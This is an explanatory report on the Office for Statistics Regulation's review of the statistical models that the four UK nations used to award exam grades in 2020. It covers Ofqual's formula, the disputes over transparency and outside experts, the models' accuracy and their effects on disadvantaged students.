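# The Office for Statistics Regulation's review of the 2020 exam grading models

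## How exam grades were calculated in 2020 and why the models were reviewed

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) reviews the statistical models used to produce school exam grades across the United Kingdom in summer 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The office, known as the OSR, is the part of the UK Statistics Authority that regulates official statistics. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each used their own model, and all four abandoned the results after public protest. The OSR's main conclusion was that public confidence in a model depends as much on openness, communication and understanding what the public will accept as on technical design. It considered these important at every stage, from the first decision to use a model through to its deployment. The OSR addressed this conclusion to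 every public body that uses data to support decisions.

### From cancelled exams to withdrawn grades

Pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take GCSEs at about 16 and, if they stay on, A levels at about 18, often with AS levels in the year between. Scotland has its own National 5, Higher and Advanced Higher courses. Universities offer places on condition that applicants reach particular grades, so exam results determine where many of them go next. The qualification regulators are Ofqual in England, the Scottish Qualifications Authority (SQA) in Scotland, Qualifications Wales in Wales, and CCEA in Northern Ireland. SQA and CCEA also award qualifications.

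Ministers in England and Wales cancelled the summer exams on 18 March 2020. Scotland followed a day later, and Northern Ireland cancelled its exams too. On 23 March the Education Secretary for England told Parliament that exam boards would instead calculate grades, which would follow a similar pattern to other years, so that 2020 students would not suffer because of the circumstances. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the interim report on the English model, treats that instruction as a starting point. The Scottish and Welsh governments also wanted standards to stay steady from year to year.

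For every subject, each school or college in England, known in the exam system as a centre, submitted a centre assessment grade for each student, meaning the grade it thought the student would most likely have achieved, and a rank order of its students from strongest to weakest. Awarding these grades unchanged would have broken the ministers' instruction by a wide margin. The share of A-level entries at A*, the top grade, would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Teachers told Ofqual that they had generally considered how each student would perform on a good day. Some centres were also more generous than others, so a student's grade would have depended partly on how optimistic their centre was. Ofqual gave this variation as the main reason for standardisation, the statistical adjustment of centres' judgements to a common national standard.

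Scotland published its results first, on 4 August. SQA's *2020 National Qualifications and Awards Results* (2020) reports that 133,762 of 511,070 entries (26.2%) were adjusted, 93% of them downward. On 11 August, the Deputy First Minister directed SQA to award the centres' estimates instead. Students whose grades had been adjusted upward kept the higher grade, according to SQA's *Information 2020* (2020).

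The other three nations were due to release A-level results on 13 August. On 12 August, the Welsh education minister promised that nobody's A-level grade would fall below the AS grade they already held. Schools had already received the results that morning, so the exam board had to reissue those that the promise affected, according to Senedd Research's *Coronavirus changes to how A levels are awarded* (2020). Wales still dropped its model, which had lowered 42% of teachers' A-level predictions, according to Tes' *Welsh U-turn over GCSE and A level grading* (2020).

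On 17 August, four days after results day, Wales, Northern Ireland and England all agreed to give students the higher of their centre assessment grade and their calculated grade, the one produced by standardisation. The Northern Ireland Department of Education's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) gave the main reason for the change there as keeping local students level with their peers elsewhere in the UK. The new rule also applied to GCSE results, which were due on 20 August.

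### Ofqual's model, step by step

Ofqual called its method the direct centre performance model and chose it after testing several models on earlier years' results. The model predicted how many of each grade a centre should get in a subject, and the centre's rank order of its students then determined who received them. Ofqual illustrated the calculation with an example centre that entered 35 students for an A level in 2020.

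The calculation began with the centre's own past results. Between 2017 and 2019, the centre entered 89 students for the subject, and 38 of them (42.7%) achieved a B or better. This percentage is c in the formula below.

Ofqual then adjusted for whether the centre's 2020 students were stronger or weaker than its earlier ones, based on their prior attainment. At A level, this meant a student's average GCSE score. Ofqual divided past students across the country into ten bands by that score and calculated what share of each band had reached each grade in the subject. In the top band, 94.5% had achieved at least a B, compared with 26.3% in the fifth band and 4.1% in the bottom band. At these national rates, 38.3% of the centre's earlier students (p) and 43.7% of its 2020 students (q) would be expected to achieve at least a B, so the 2020 group appeared stronger by 5.4 percentage points.

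Some students had no usable GCSE record, and Ofqual did not want a comparison based on a fraction of the class to carry full weight. It therefore scaled the adjustment by r, the lower of two proportions: the share of past students with prior-attainment data, about 96% here, and the share of current students with it, 31 out of 35 or 0.89. The predicted share at grade B or above was then

P = c + r(q − p) = 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%.

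If no student had a GCSE record, r would be zero and the prediction would simply repeat the centre's past results.

The formula uses only the difference between q and p, so a centre's past advantage or shortfall against the national rates carried forward into 2020. The example centre had beaten those rates (42.7% against 38.3%) and kept its advantage. A centre that had fallen short kept its shortfall even if its teaching had since improved, because the prediction could rise with a stronger intake but not with better teaching.

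Ofqual rounded the predicted percentages to whole students. The model predicted that 47.5% of the 35 students, or 16.6, would achieve a B or better, so Ofqual gave those grades to the 17 students the centre had ranked highest. The model also predicted that 96.9%, or 34 students after rounding, would achieve at least an E, the lowest pass. The student ranked 35th was therefore notionally ungraded. The teacher's submitted grade could not change this, because the formula did not use teachers' grades for a class of this size, and the student's own GCSE results counted only as part of the group's average. The model predicted a fail because four of the 89 earlier students had failed.

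These grades were notional because one national step remained. Ofqual converted every student's position into a mark on an artificial scale, with 100 marks to each grade, so that an E began at 100 and a B at 400. It then set a single cut-score for each grade across all exam boards, at the point where the national results best matched the national prediction for the subject. If a cut-score shifted, the grades of the students closest to it changed first. In the example, Ofqual's formula gives the student ranked 17th a mark of about 401, so almost any rise in the national cut-score for a B would have lowered that student's grade to a C. The last student gets a mark of about 46 and would have received an E only if the cut-score for that grade had fallen by more than half.

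### Small classes

Ofqual accepted that no statistical model could reliably predict grades for very small groups, because the results of three or four past students are little guide to how the next will do. It used centre assessment grades for these groups instead. A sharp cut-off in group size would have treated two nearly identical classes very differently. Ofqual also considered a smooth formula based on statistical error, but this would have left teachers' grades with a noticeable influence even in fairly large centres. It chose a taper, which gradually reduced the weight of teachers' grades as group size increased.

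Ofqual measured the size of an entry by the harmonic mean of the numbers of current and past students in the data, which stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. A class of 30 at a centre with only three past students in the subject has a harmonic mean of about 5.5, so it counts as tiny, which is sensible given how little history there is. Ofqual used the centre's own grades when the mean was below 5 and let the model alone set the distribution when it was above 15. From 5 to 15, it blended the two, with the weight on the centre's grades falling steadily from 100% to zero.

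For a centre with 8 current students and 24 past ones, the harmonic mean is 12, so the weight on the teachers' grades is (15 − 12) / (15 − 5), or 30%. If the teachers had put 80% of the class at B or above and the model had predicted 50%, the blended figure would be 59%. Rank order still decided which students received those grades. Centres with no past results in a subject were given a size of zero, so their students received the teachers' grades unaltered.

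This exception was common at A level. In the 2019 data that Ofqual used to design the rule, 52.6% of A-level entries had a size of 15 or less, counting each centre's entry in each subject as one. These entries contained only 18.5% of the students. At GCSE, the corresponding share of students was 5.3% in one group of subjects and under 1% in the other.

Ofqual knew that the rule would favour students in small classes, because it expected teachers' grades to be generous and the model removed that generosity only in large classes. It could have lowered grades at larger centres to offset the rise in national totals, but decided that this would penalise students who had not caused the problem, so it let the totals rise. To estimate the effect, it ran a simulation in which teachers placed 30% of students one grade too high. The share of grades at A or above rose by 0.89 percentage points across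 all A levels, but the share at A* rose by 12.8 points in Classical Greek, which few students take and mostly in small groups.

### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

Unlike Ofqual, SQA started with the teachers' grades and changed them only where a centre's results differed too much from its past results. Scottish centres placed students in 19 fine bands and ranked them within each band. SQA then checked the share of students at each grade against a permitted range. Priestley (2020), in *National Qualifications experience 2020*, an inquiry for the Scottish Government, describes how SQA set that range. For each year from 2016 to 2019, it ranked all centres by the share of their entries that achieved a given grade and divided the ranking into 20 bands. A centre's results could range from two of these bands below its worst year to two above its best. Where estimates fell outside the range,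 SQA used an optimisation program to search for the smallest number of grade changes that would satisfy both the centre's limits and a set of national limits, without changing the rank order. Centres with no history in a course kept their estimates.

The Welsh A-level model was based on better evidence, because most Welsh students had taken AS exams in 2019 and those marks make up 40% of the full A level. *Awarding grades for the June 2020 examination series* (2020), the methods report by the Welsh exam board WJEC, compares four approaches and finds that the one built on AS marks predicted past results most accurately. WJEC used each student's AS marks to estimate marks for the papers they had not sat, and converted the totals into grades. It then pooled the grades for each centre and reassigned them according to the centre's rank order of students. A student with a strong AS result but a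 low rank could therefore receive a grade generated by someone else's marks, which helps to explain why the minister promised that A-level grades would not fall below AS grades. For AS levels, Wales used a version of Ofqual's model.

Less detail is available on Northern Ireland. CCEA's *Awarding for GCSE, AS and A Level Qualifications Summer 2020* (2020), guidance for schools published before the results, describes A-level grades as a combination of centre assessment grades, rank orders and statistical predictions based on previous student performance. In answers to school leaders, CCEA (2020) said that GCSE results would inform the expected national outcomes. In Northern Ireland too, the rank order ultimately determined which student received which grade.

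### The OSR's review

The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for statisticians in the UK, wrote to the OSR on 14 August, the day after A-level results, asking for a review of the models and how the regulators had implemented them. Ministers had dropped the calculated grades by the time the OSR replied on 18 August. In that reply, *Ed Humpherson to RSS*, the OSR's Director General said that a review was still worthwhile and would concentrate on how the regulators had developed their models (Humpherson, 2020).

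The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) reviewed the models against the Code of Practice for Statistics, its standard for official statistics. The Code has three pillars: trustworthiness, which concerns the people and organisations that produce statistics; quality, which concerns data, methods and checking; and value, which concerns whether the statistics serve the public good. The OSR acknowledged that the Code was not written with grading algorithms in mind and extended its principles to cover them.

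A letter from the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) to Ofqual set out two questions. The first was how far the regulators had supported public confidence in the results through the way they developed and communicated the models. This covered governance, openness, ethics, public acceptability and the role of appeals. The second was how far the algorithms suited their intended purpose, which covered the choice of model, its limitations, the quality of the data and the checks on the output. The OSR relied on published documents and on meetings, mainly with the regulators. In November it also held seminars with organisations that work on modelling and artificial intelligence, to find out how the review's lessons might apply elsewhere.

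An expert oversight group gave technical advice. Its members were Sir Ian Diamond, the National Statistician; Sir David Norgrove, chair of the UK Statistics Authority; David Hand of Imperial College London; and Sir David Spiegelhalter of the University of Cambridge (Office for Statistics Regulation, *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models designed for awarding 2020*, 2020). The group had plenty of statistical expertise but was not very independent of official statistics. Norgrove chaired the OSR's parent body, and Diamond headed the government's Analysis Function, which several of the recommendations were for.

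The OSR did not examine how the models affected individual students' results, or take a view on whether ministers should have chosen another way to award grades without exams. Compliance with other legal frameworks was outside its remit. It drew lessons for other public bodies from the four cases, but declined to judge how well any regulator had performed.

The review took longer than planned. In August, Humpherson promised findings in September. The letter to Ofqual gave the end of October, and by 11 November the OSR was aiming for 30 November. On 25 November it postponed publication to the new year, partly to work out how the review could improve future models and partly to give the regulators enough time to comment. The report appeared on 2 March 2021. By then the government had cancelled a second summer of exams, and in January the Education Secretary had promised to put "our trust in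 teachers rather than algorithms". The OSR quoted that line to illustrate its concern that public bodies would now avoid statistical models for fear of another backlash.

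## What the review found on transparency, outside advice and public engagement

Before results day, the regulators told the public much of how they would award grades, but not exactly how the models would calculate them. They ran consultations and made explanatory videos, then published technical documentation on results day. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), the regulators did not publish the full methods sooner because they had little time to develop the models, did not want to make students anxious, and worried that centres would submit different grades if they knew how a model would use them. The OSR accepted that explaining a model while still building it would always be hard, but thought that more public discussion of the models' limitations, and of the appeals meant to deal with them, might have helped.

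### The case for waiting until results day

On 12 August 2020, the day before A-level results, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2020) issued a statement supporting the regulators' decisions not to publish their models in advance. It said that early publication could have influenced centre assessment grades, and that several organisations might have tried to recreate the models and produced confusing or conflicting estimates before the official results. Six days later, the OSR agreed to review how the regulators had developed the models, which meant examining a decision it had already supported.

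The first reason no longer applied by the summer. Schools in England had submitted their grades and rank orders in June, and nothing Ofqual published afterwards could have changed them. In its letter of 14 August asking for the review, the Royal Statistical Society accepted that the regulators could not have produced a detailed algorithm before schools submitted their grades, because they would have had no data to test it on. But it argued that nobody could have gamed the system after that.

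The worry about rival estimates was more convincing. A school already had much of what it needed to run Ofqual's formula: its past results, its students' GCSE records and its own rank order. With the full method and the national figures, it could have estimated its students' calculated grades closely, but not exactly, because Ofqual set the national cut-scores last. On 6 August, Ofqual (2020) told the chair of the House of Commons Education Committee that publishing the complete method might reveal results early or lead students to believe wrongly that they knew them. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later gave MPs a similar explanation and also cited the risk of influencing teachers' grades, according to FE Week's *Ofqual and the exams fiasco*.

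These are reasons to withhold a working formula, but the Royal Statistical Society wanted the regulators only to set out the options they had considered, the evidence for each, and why they preferred one. It said that only a general verbal description of Ofqual's proposed model had appeared before the Scottish results. The description did not make clear that the model would keep national results within a percentage point or two of earlier years, treat teachers' rankings as free of error, and count a student's own earlier results only towards the assessment of their centre. Ofqual could have explained each of these choices in a sentence or two without enabling any student to work out a grade. The Society also thought the timing mattered for fairness, because people should be able to judge a procedure before they know who will gain or lose from it.

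In July, MPs on the Education Committee called on Ofqual to publish the model immediately so that others could scrutinise it, according to HEPI, a higher education think tank. Tes reported that the MPs wanted outsiders to be able to check it for bias against particular groups of students. After the results came out, the committee said Ofqual should have published alternatives as well as the model it chose, Tes reported.

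The OSR and the Royal Statistical Society also disagreed about what counted as openness on results day. In its August statement, the OSR cited SQA as an example of a regulator that had published its methods alongside its results. Six days earlier, the Society had complained in its *RSS EPAG statement on grade adjustment in 2020 examinations in the UK* (2020) that the detailed Scottish algorithm was still unavailable. The Society argued that without it, nobody could tell which kinds of students the adjustment had affected most, or who had the strongest grounds for appeal.

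### The dispute over outside experts

The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) found "limited professional statistical consensus" on the method. The regulators had done extensive analysis and consulted people who knew qualifications and education well, but they had not exposed their methods to the widest possible range of experts. The OSR thought broader technical challenge might have produced more agreement, but acknowledged that time was short.

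Lack of time is only part of the explanation, because outside help was available. In April, Sharon Witherspoon, the Royal Statistical Society's vice-president for education, wrote to Ofqual and the Department for Education offering statistical expertise, according to the Society's *RSS alerts Ofqual to stats issues relating to 2020 exam grading*. The Society questioned whether teachers' grades would be systematically high, how certain the rankings would be, and whether centres' results were stable enough from year to year to be given so much weight.

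Ofqual brought together a panel of assessment and statistical experts, mentioned in its *Analysis of consultation responses* (2020). The Royal Statistical Society felt that too few of the panel's members were independent of government and the qualification regulators, and suggested two of its own Fellows. Ofqual said it could consider them only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement. The Society objected to the terms, and the Fellows never took part.

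The dispute became public with the Royal Statistical Society's letter of 14 August. The Society said the agreement would have prevented the Fellows from commenting "in any way" on the final choice of model for some years. It added that Ofqual had never officially answered its questions about the terms.

Taylor replied for Ofqual (2020) on 21 August that the Society was wrong on both counts. He wrote that the agreement covered only confidential information shared within the group, so that members could speak freely and see unpublished analyses. They could say what they liked about anything Ofqual had published, including the details of the model, which it released on results day. Ofqual had also replied to the Society's concerns on 3 July. Taylor complained that the Society's letter had spread suspicion of Ofqual's process and called into question the reputations of the experts who did take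 part. He said Ofqual would publish the agreement.

In its rejoinder of 24 August, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) accepted that the Fellows could have discussed whatever Ofqual chose to publish. It objected that group members would have had to keep any unpublished discussion secret for five years, including discussion of who set the limit on grade inflation, how they set it and whether it suited the task. On 13 May the Society had also asked whether Ofqual would minute the meetings and whether the minutes would be open to freedom of information requests, so that dissenting views would go on the public record. Ofqual replied by email 51 days later and, by the Society's account, answered none of this. Ofqual suggested instead that the Fellows had never been meant to join the group and would have advised it one to one.

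The two sides' views of the agreement were closer than the tone of their letters suggests. Both understood that advisers could discuss what Ofqual had published but nothing else. The Society's phrase "in any way" was therefore too strong, and the Society retreated from it in its second letter. But the arrangement left Ofqual to decide how much its advisers could say, so the public would have seen them as a less useful independent check. Taylor himself described the July email, sent less than six weeks before A-level results, as giving assurances about the agreement's purpose, which is consistent with the Society's complaint that it did not address the terms.

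Taylor's letter also said Ofqual was exploring how to give researchers access to its full dataset through a secure Office for National Statistics service, so that they could test other approaches. When the OSR published its review in March 2021, Ofqual was still working with other departments to make data available, according to Schools Week's *Watchdog fears public bodies will avoid statistical models following exam grading backlash*.

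### A different use for the statistics

*RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review of the use of models*, the Royal Statistical Society's response to the review, describes a basic design choice that the regulators never put to the public. They used statistics to adjust individual students' results, which held down grade inflation but gave many students different grades from the ones their teachers had given them. They could instead have used statistics to identify schools whose grades looked out of line, and then queried how those schools had arrived at them. Fewer individual grades would have changed, but national results would have risen by more than governments seemed to want. The Society thought the regulators had dismissed this option because of time pressure, and believed it could have been legal and fair. Cambridge Assessment, which runs one of England's exam boards, had also raised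 it.

The Society did not estimate how far grades would have risen. Accepting every teacher's grade would have nearly doubled the share of A-level entries at A*. Querying the most generous schools would have removed some of that increase, but it would have done little about the mild optimism most teachers shared, because a school about as generous as the others does not stand out. Ministers would therefore have had to relax their instruction that grades should follow a similar pattern to other years. The Society thought they should have, and called the limit on grade inflation too low.

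Scotland's model partly resembled the Society's approach, because SQA intervened only where a centre's results fell outside a permitted range, but a computer program then made the changes. Under the Society's approach, a school with an unusually strong year group could have explained its results before anyone lowered its grades. This would have required many conversations with schools in a few weeks of summer, and it is unclear how many the regulators could have managed.

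Statistics cannot settle how much grade inflation to allow. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI in the public sector* (2024) describes this as a political judgement built into Ofqual's algorithm, along with how to be fair to individual students. An algorithm can embed such judgements even when it works exactly as intended on complete data. The Society complained that, despite the regulators' consultation in 2020, people had no early opportunity to compare different approaches and their consequences.

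### What the regulators asked the public

The Office for Statistics Regulation found that all four regulators had engaged widely, particularly at the start. Before opening its formal consultation, Ofqual had spoken to exam boards and to groups representing teachers and school leaders, sought the views of student groups, and heard from many individual students and parents.

The OSR criticised the regulators' acceptability testing, which means finding out before a model is used whether the people affected would accept it and its results. Some countries did little testing. Where regulators did test, they mostly asked about the process for calculating grades rather than its effect on individuals. The OSR thought regulators may have underestimated the risk of public concern as a result.

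Most people might agree that regulators should adjust teachers' grades to a common standard, but some of them would object on learning that a student could be heading for a fail because a few earlier students at the same centre had failed, as in Ofqual's worked example. Ofqual had tested its models on earlier years' results, so it could have shown people realistic cases like this one without revealing anybody's 2020 grade.

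### What people knew about a normal year

The OSR also thought that unfamiliarity played a part. Statistics help to set grade boundaries every year, alongside expert judgement, and students sometimes get worse results than they expected. Most people know little about this process but accept it because it is well established. Faced with the 2020 method, they may have assumed that a machine was taking over a job that humans had always done. The OSR thought this impression was very hard for the regulators to correct in the time they had.

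England usually sets grades using a system called comparable outcomes. Exam boards use students' earlier results to predict how a national year group should perform, then use that prediction to guide where they set the grade boundaries. Tes (2020) argued that Ofqual's model was essentially the same, and that comparable outcomes had been countering grade inflation for most of a decade. A known flaw of the system is that it makes real improvements in standards hard to recognise.

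The 2020 models did use statistics differently from a normal year, when statistics help to set a national boundary and the student's own exam paper decides which side of it they fall on. Guy Nason, a statistician at Imperial College London, explained the difference in an analysis of the Scottish method covered by Tes' *SQA results day 2020*. He wrote that other students only loosely influence a grade in a national exam, because the whole country's results go into setting the boundaries. Under SQA's system, what students and teachers at a student's own centre had been doing could change that student's grade. He compared this to a driving test whose result depended on what had been happening in the driver's home town. People who understood the normal system well might have worried less about the use of statistics and more about the use of their school's record.

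### Whether earlier openness would have raised confidence

The four cases cannot show whether publishing the full method before results day would have protected public confidence, because none of the regulators did so and all of them lost it. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) said only that more discussion "may have helped". *Securing public confidence in algorithms*, the OSR's report on the review, says that public confidence does not come from doing one or two things really well.

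*Trust and official statistics* (Rodgers, 2026), a literature review that the OSR later commissioned, gives some reason to doubt that openness is the main component of public trust. In a 2019 survey, slightly more people described scientists as secretive (44%) than as open (41%), yet 74% of people in a separate poll said they trusted scientists. Rodgers, who wrote the review during a three-month placement as a doctoral student, suggests that competence may matter more than openness, at least for scientists. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different surveys, and neither survey was about regulators or algorithms.

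Some other studies Rodgers covers are more relevant to the exam models. In a large experiment with COVID-19 figures, telling people in words that a number was uncertain made them trust it less, although giving a numerical range may limit the loss of trust if the figure is later revised. A study of embryo research, a contentious subject, found that people who learned more about the science became more negative towards it. Rodgers also warns that superficial engagement can reduce trust, which would be a risk for any consultation on a model that officials had already settled.

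Other evidence in the review supports openness. Rodgers analysed 1,232 answers to a 2024 survey question about what might increase the public's trust in official statistics. Respondents asked for clear explanations of methods, paper trails they could follow, and honesty about limitations. In research on the news media, 54% of people said they would be more likely to trust journalists who explained their decisions. These are people's predictions about themselves, which are weaker evidence than an experiment. Rodgers draws a useful distinction between giving people more information and explaining the decisions behind it, and recommends the second, which is close to what the Royal Statistical Society had wanted from Ofqual.

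Early publication could also have been worthwhile even if it made no one more trusting. Rodgers quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that the aim should be more trust in the trustworthy and less in the untrustworthy. If a model has serious faults, openness should reduce confidence in it, preferably early. The Royal Statistical Society conceded on 6 August that a public discussion might not have led to consensus, but thought it could have improved the adjustment procedure before students received their grades. Objections in early July would have given ministers and regulators several weeks to change the model or choose another approach. Instead, the full methods came out on the same day as the grades, when universities were already using those grades to make decisions.

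## What the review found on quality checks, historical data and individual results

The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) found that the regulators had placed high confidence in their models. Each model had to predict a single grade for every student on every course, keep national standards steady and avoid disadvantaging any group. The OSR judged that the regulators did not fully communicate the models' limitations or the uncertainty in the results. A student who received a C, for example, could not tell whether a B had been nearly as likely.

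### How often Ofqual's model was right

The documents that Ofqual published on results day included an estimate of the model's accuracy. Nobody had sat exams in 2020, so Ofqual tested the model on the students of 2019. It predicted their grades from earlier years' results and compared the predictions with the grades they had achieved. It ranked the students within each centre by their marks in the 2019 exams.

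In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model came within one grade of the actual result for more than 90% of students. That count excludes centres with fewer than ten students in the subject, most of which would in practice have received teachers' grades or a blend of those and the model's grades. With every centre included, the number of subjects falls to 41.

"Within one grade" is a loose standard for A levels, which have seven possible results, including a fail. A predicted B counted as accurate if the student had actually achieved an A, a B or a C, and a university place can depend on the difference. The share of students whose predicted grade was exactly right ranged from 26.7% in Italian to 67.9% in history. In maths, the largest subject, it was 60.6%, so about 33,000 of the 83,898 students would have received the wrong grade, about 3,300 of them by two grades or more. Across all A levels,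 weighted by the number of students in each subject, it was about 61%. At GCSE, where Ofqual could test only 22 subjects, it ranged from 33.7% in dance to 74.5% in English language.

Ofqual argued that these rates were broadly comparable with a normal year. An earlier Ofqual study had estimated how often examiners' marking leads to the same grade as a senior examiner's would, and the results covered a similar range. However, Ofqual's comparison assumed that centres had ranked their students correctly. The test had the same assumption built in, because its rankings came from the same exams whose results the model was used to predict. Teachers in 2020 had to rank students without seeing any exam. Research that Ofqual cited puts the correlation between teachers' estimates and actual grades at 0.76 to 0.85, which is strong but still allows for many misplaced students. The 61% figure was therefore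 probably optimistic for classes large enough for the model to set the grades.

The two kinds of error also differ for students. When examiners disagree about a student's work, somebody can mark it again. This wasn't possible for a student whose grade the model got wrong, because there was no exam script.

Teachers' grades were not obviously more accurate. Ofqual summarised earlier research as showing that about half of teachers' estimates are right, a third are too high and a sixth are too low. Most of that research concerned grades predicted for university applications, which teachers may have had reasons to inflate. A better formula would not have helped much either. Ofqual compared its chosen model with ten alternatives in four A-level subjects. One alternative was more accurate in all four, but by less than two percentage points each time. Past results, prior attainment and a ranking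 do not contain enough information to determine one person's grade reliably, which supports the OSR's complaint about overconfidence more than a fault in the formula would.

Ofqual tested the model in April and May. According to Tes, the Education Committee later complained that Ofqual had not told it the model was only about 60% accurate, although the chief regulator gave evidence in June.

### How many grades changed

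Of 718,276 A-level grades in England, Ofqual left 58.7% as the centre had submitted them, raised 2.2% and lowered 39.1%, or about 281,000. Most reductions were by one grade, but around 25,000 were by two or more, including roughly 1,400 by at least three. Because most students take several A levels, far more than 39% of them had at least one grade lowered. Teaching Times' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* (2021) reports that the return to teachers' grades raised at least one A-level result for two-thirds of students.

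Ofqual's summary emphasised that 96.4% of calculated grades were the same as the centre's grade or within one grade of it. Although this figure resembles the accuracy figures, it measures how far the model moved from grades that Ofqual itself considered too generous, and it would have been 100% if Ofqual had left the centres' grades unchanged.

Reductions on this scale followed from the instruction to keep results similar to other years. The share of A-level entries at A* fell from 13.9% in the teachers' grades to 8.9% in the calculated grades. Across all grades, the difference between the teachers' national totals and the calculated ones was a net reduction of about 41 grade steps per 100 entries. Any other method that produced the same totals would have required the same net reduction, and the model determined which students' grades were lowered to achieve it.

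### Checking individual results

The OSR praised much of the quality assurance. The regulators had given centres detailed guidance on the data to submit and had analysed the results extensively, but largely in aggregate. People reviewed few individual results before release, and the regulators expected appeals to deal with any problems. The media then focused on students whose grades were far below their teachers' predictions. The OSR called the concerns about these students "predictable" and said that checks on a model should include such cases.

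Exam boards sent Ofqual nearly complete results about a week before publication. That was too little time to investigate 25,000 large reductions, but enough to look at the 1,400 or so largest, though it is less clear what a reviewer could have done about them. Ofqual attributed some of the large reductions to centres whose grades were very much higher than their past results, so not all were mistakes. To tell these cases from injustices, a reviewer would have needed evidence of the student's work from the school, and the process had no stage for collecting it. The OSR did not examine individual results itself, so it criticised the lack of a check without establishing how many grades were wrong.

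Appeals were a poor substitute, partly because of timing. As the OSR noted, decisions about young people's lives were made on the day the grades came out, so an appeal could succeed after the university had already given the student's place away. The grounds for appeal were also narrow. On 12 August, Halfon (2020), the Conservative MP who chaired the Education Committee, wrote that students would find it "incredibly hard" to prove bias or discrimination to the standard Ofqual had set. Ofqual also offered exams in the autumn, but those came too late for most courses starting that year. The OSR advised public bodies to be clear about when and on what grounds people can appeal against a decision supported by a model.

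The Scottish and Welsh governments and Northern Ireland's Department of Education commissioned their own independent reviews, mainly to decide what to do about exams in 2021. The OSR addressed its advice on checking models to any public body that uses them.

### Warnings before results day

MPs had heard about the likely problem cases well before August. HEPI's *Halfon right* describes evidence from a research centre at University College London, which warned that using past results could penalise "atypical" students, such as high achievers at historically low-performing schools. Schools Week's *Grading system risks ‘inaccuracy and bias’ against disadvantaged pupils, MPs warn* reports that on 10 July the Education Committee warned of "inaccuracy and bias" in the grading system. The article also says that improvement at schools that had recently turned themselves around would not count.

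In *COVID-19’s effects 2020 A-level grades for Matthews Arnold School in Oxford*, Huy Duong, an IT consultant, analysed the school's A-level data from 2017 to 2019 to see how well standardisation would work there. The school he chose was a non-selective state school with steady inspection ratings, and it had had the same head teacher since 2006. This was a sensible test, because if past results were a good guide anywhere, they should have been at a school this stable.

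The problem of the atypical student follows from Ofqual's formula. For example, a centre might enter 30 students for a subject in which none of its students has achieved an A* in the past three years. If the 2020 group's GCSE results are slightly better than earlier groups', the predicted share at A* might rise from zero to 1%. For 30 students, that is 0.3 of a student, which rounds to zero. Unless the national cut-score for an A* then fell, the best student in the class could get no higher than an A, however good their own record.

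### How an unbiased model can give wrong grades

Ofqual described the model's errors as unbiased, meaning that they did not systematically favour one kind of centre over another. A model can be unbiased in this sense and still give many students the wrong grade. If two schools each enter 30 students, and half of each school's past students achieved a B or better, the model gives each school 15 such grades. Had exams gone ahead, one school might have earned 18 and the other 12. The combined total of 30 is correct, but three students at the first school get a lower grade than they would have earned, and three at the second get a higher one. If both schools have the same proportion of poor students, an analysis by income would not reveal these errors.

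A school's results can vary from year to year even if the school doesn't change. If every student in a class of 30 had an even chance of a B, luck alone would make the number of Bs 12 or fewer, or 18 or more, in over a third of years. Real classes vary less than this because the results of very strong and very weak students are easier to predict. The OSR listed this variability among the reasons why grading students without exams was so difficult. A model that gives a school its expected results every year removes the variation, so some students get lower grades than they would have earned in exams.

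### Richer and poorer students

In all four countries, a centre's past results helped determine at least some students' grades, and those results reflected long-standing differences between groups. The OSR found little public discussion of this before results day. The regulators started from the premise that attainment gaps should not widen, and their analyses showed that the gaps had not widened. Many people still believed that the models had disadvantaged poorer students, and the OSR considered this belief a key cause of public dissatisfaction.

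Ofqual divided students into three groups according to how deprived their neighbourhoods were. In 2019, the share of entries achieving a C or better was 7.6 percentage points higher in the least deprived group than in the most deprived. With calculated grades in 2020, that gap was 6.4 points. At A and above, the gap narrowed from 7.6 points to 7.3. But the gap at A and above between students who were eligible for free school meals and those who were not grew. It was 6.8 points in 2018, 6.1 in 2019 and 7.1 in 2020. Ofqual regarded all these changes as normal fluctuation. The comparison leaves out about 16% of entries because Ofqual could not match the students to background data. Many of these students were probably at independent schools, which the national pupil records cover less fully.

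The figures that caused alarm compared calculated grades with teachers' grades instead of with previous years' results. Standardisation cut the share of grades at C or above by 10.42 percentage points for the poorest group and 8.34 points for the best-off, according to Tes' *A levels 2020*. The difference was apparently greater in Scotland. The Labour Party, which was campaigning on the issue at the time, said that disadvantaged pupils' Higher results had fallen by more than twice as much as those of better-off pupils. Its statement appears in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a set of emails released under freedom of information law.

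Both sides' English figures are correct. Before standardisation, about 85.0% of the poorest group's grades were at C or above, compared with about 89.3% of the best-off group's. Teachers' grades would therefore have narrowed the gap from 7.6 points in 2019 to about 4.3, but the model widened it again to 6.4. Someone who trusted the teachers would say the model took most of a real improvement away from poorer students. Schools Week's *A level results 2020 poorer pupils see greater drop in calculated grades* quotes Ofqual's explanation that better-off students already do well, which leaves less room for teachers to be overgenerous. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) fits this explanation, showing that at A and A*, the best-off students' grades fell furthest. Without exams, nobody can say how much of the narrowing was real. The premise that gaps should not widen does not settle this, because a model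 could satisfy it while cancelling out any progress poorer students had made.

Ofqual examined possible bias between groups of students several times after the calculated grades were withdrawn. Its *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged students in either the calculated or the final grades. Its fuller equality study, summarised in FE News' *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020), suggested that differences between groups would have stayed closer to those of earlier years under calculated grades than they did under teachers' grades.

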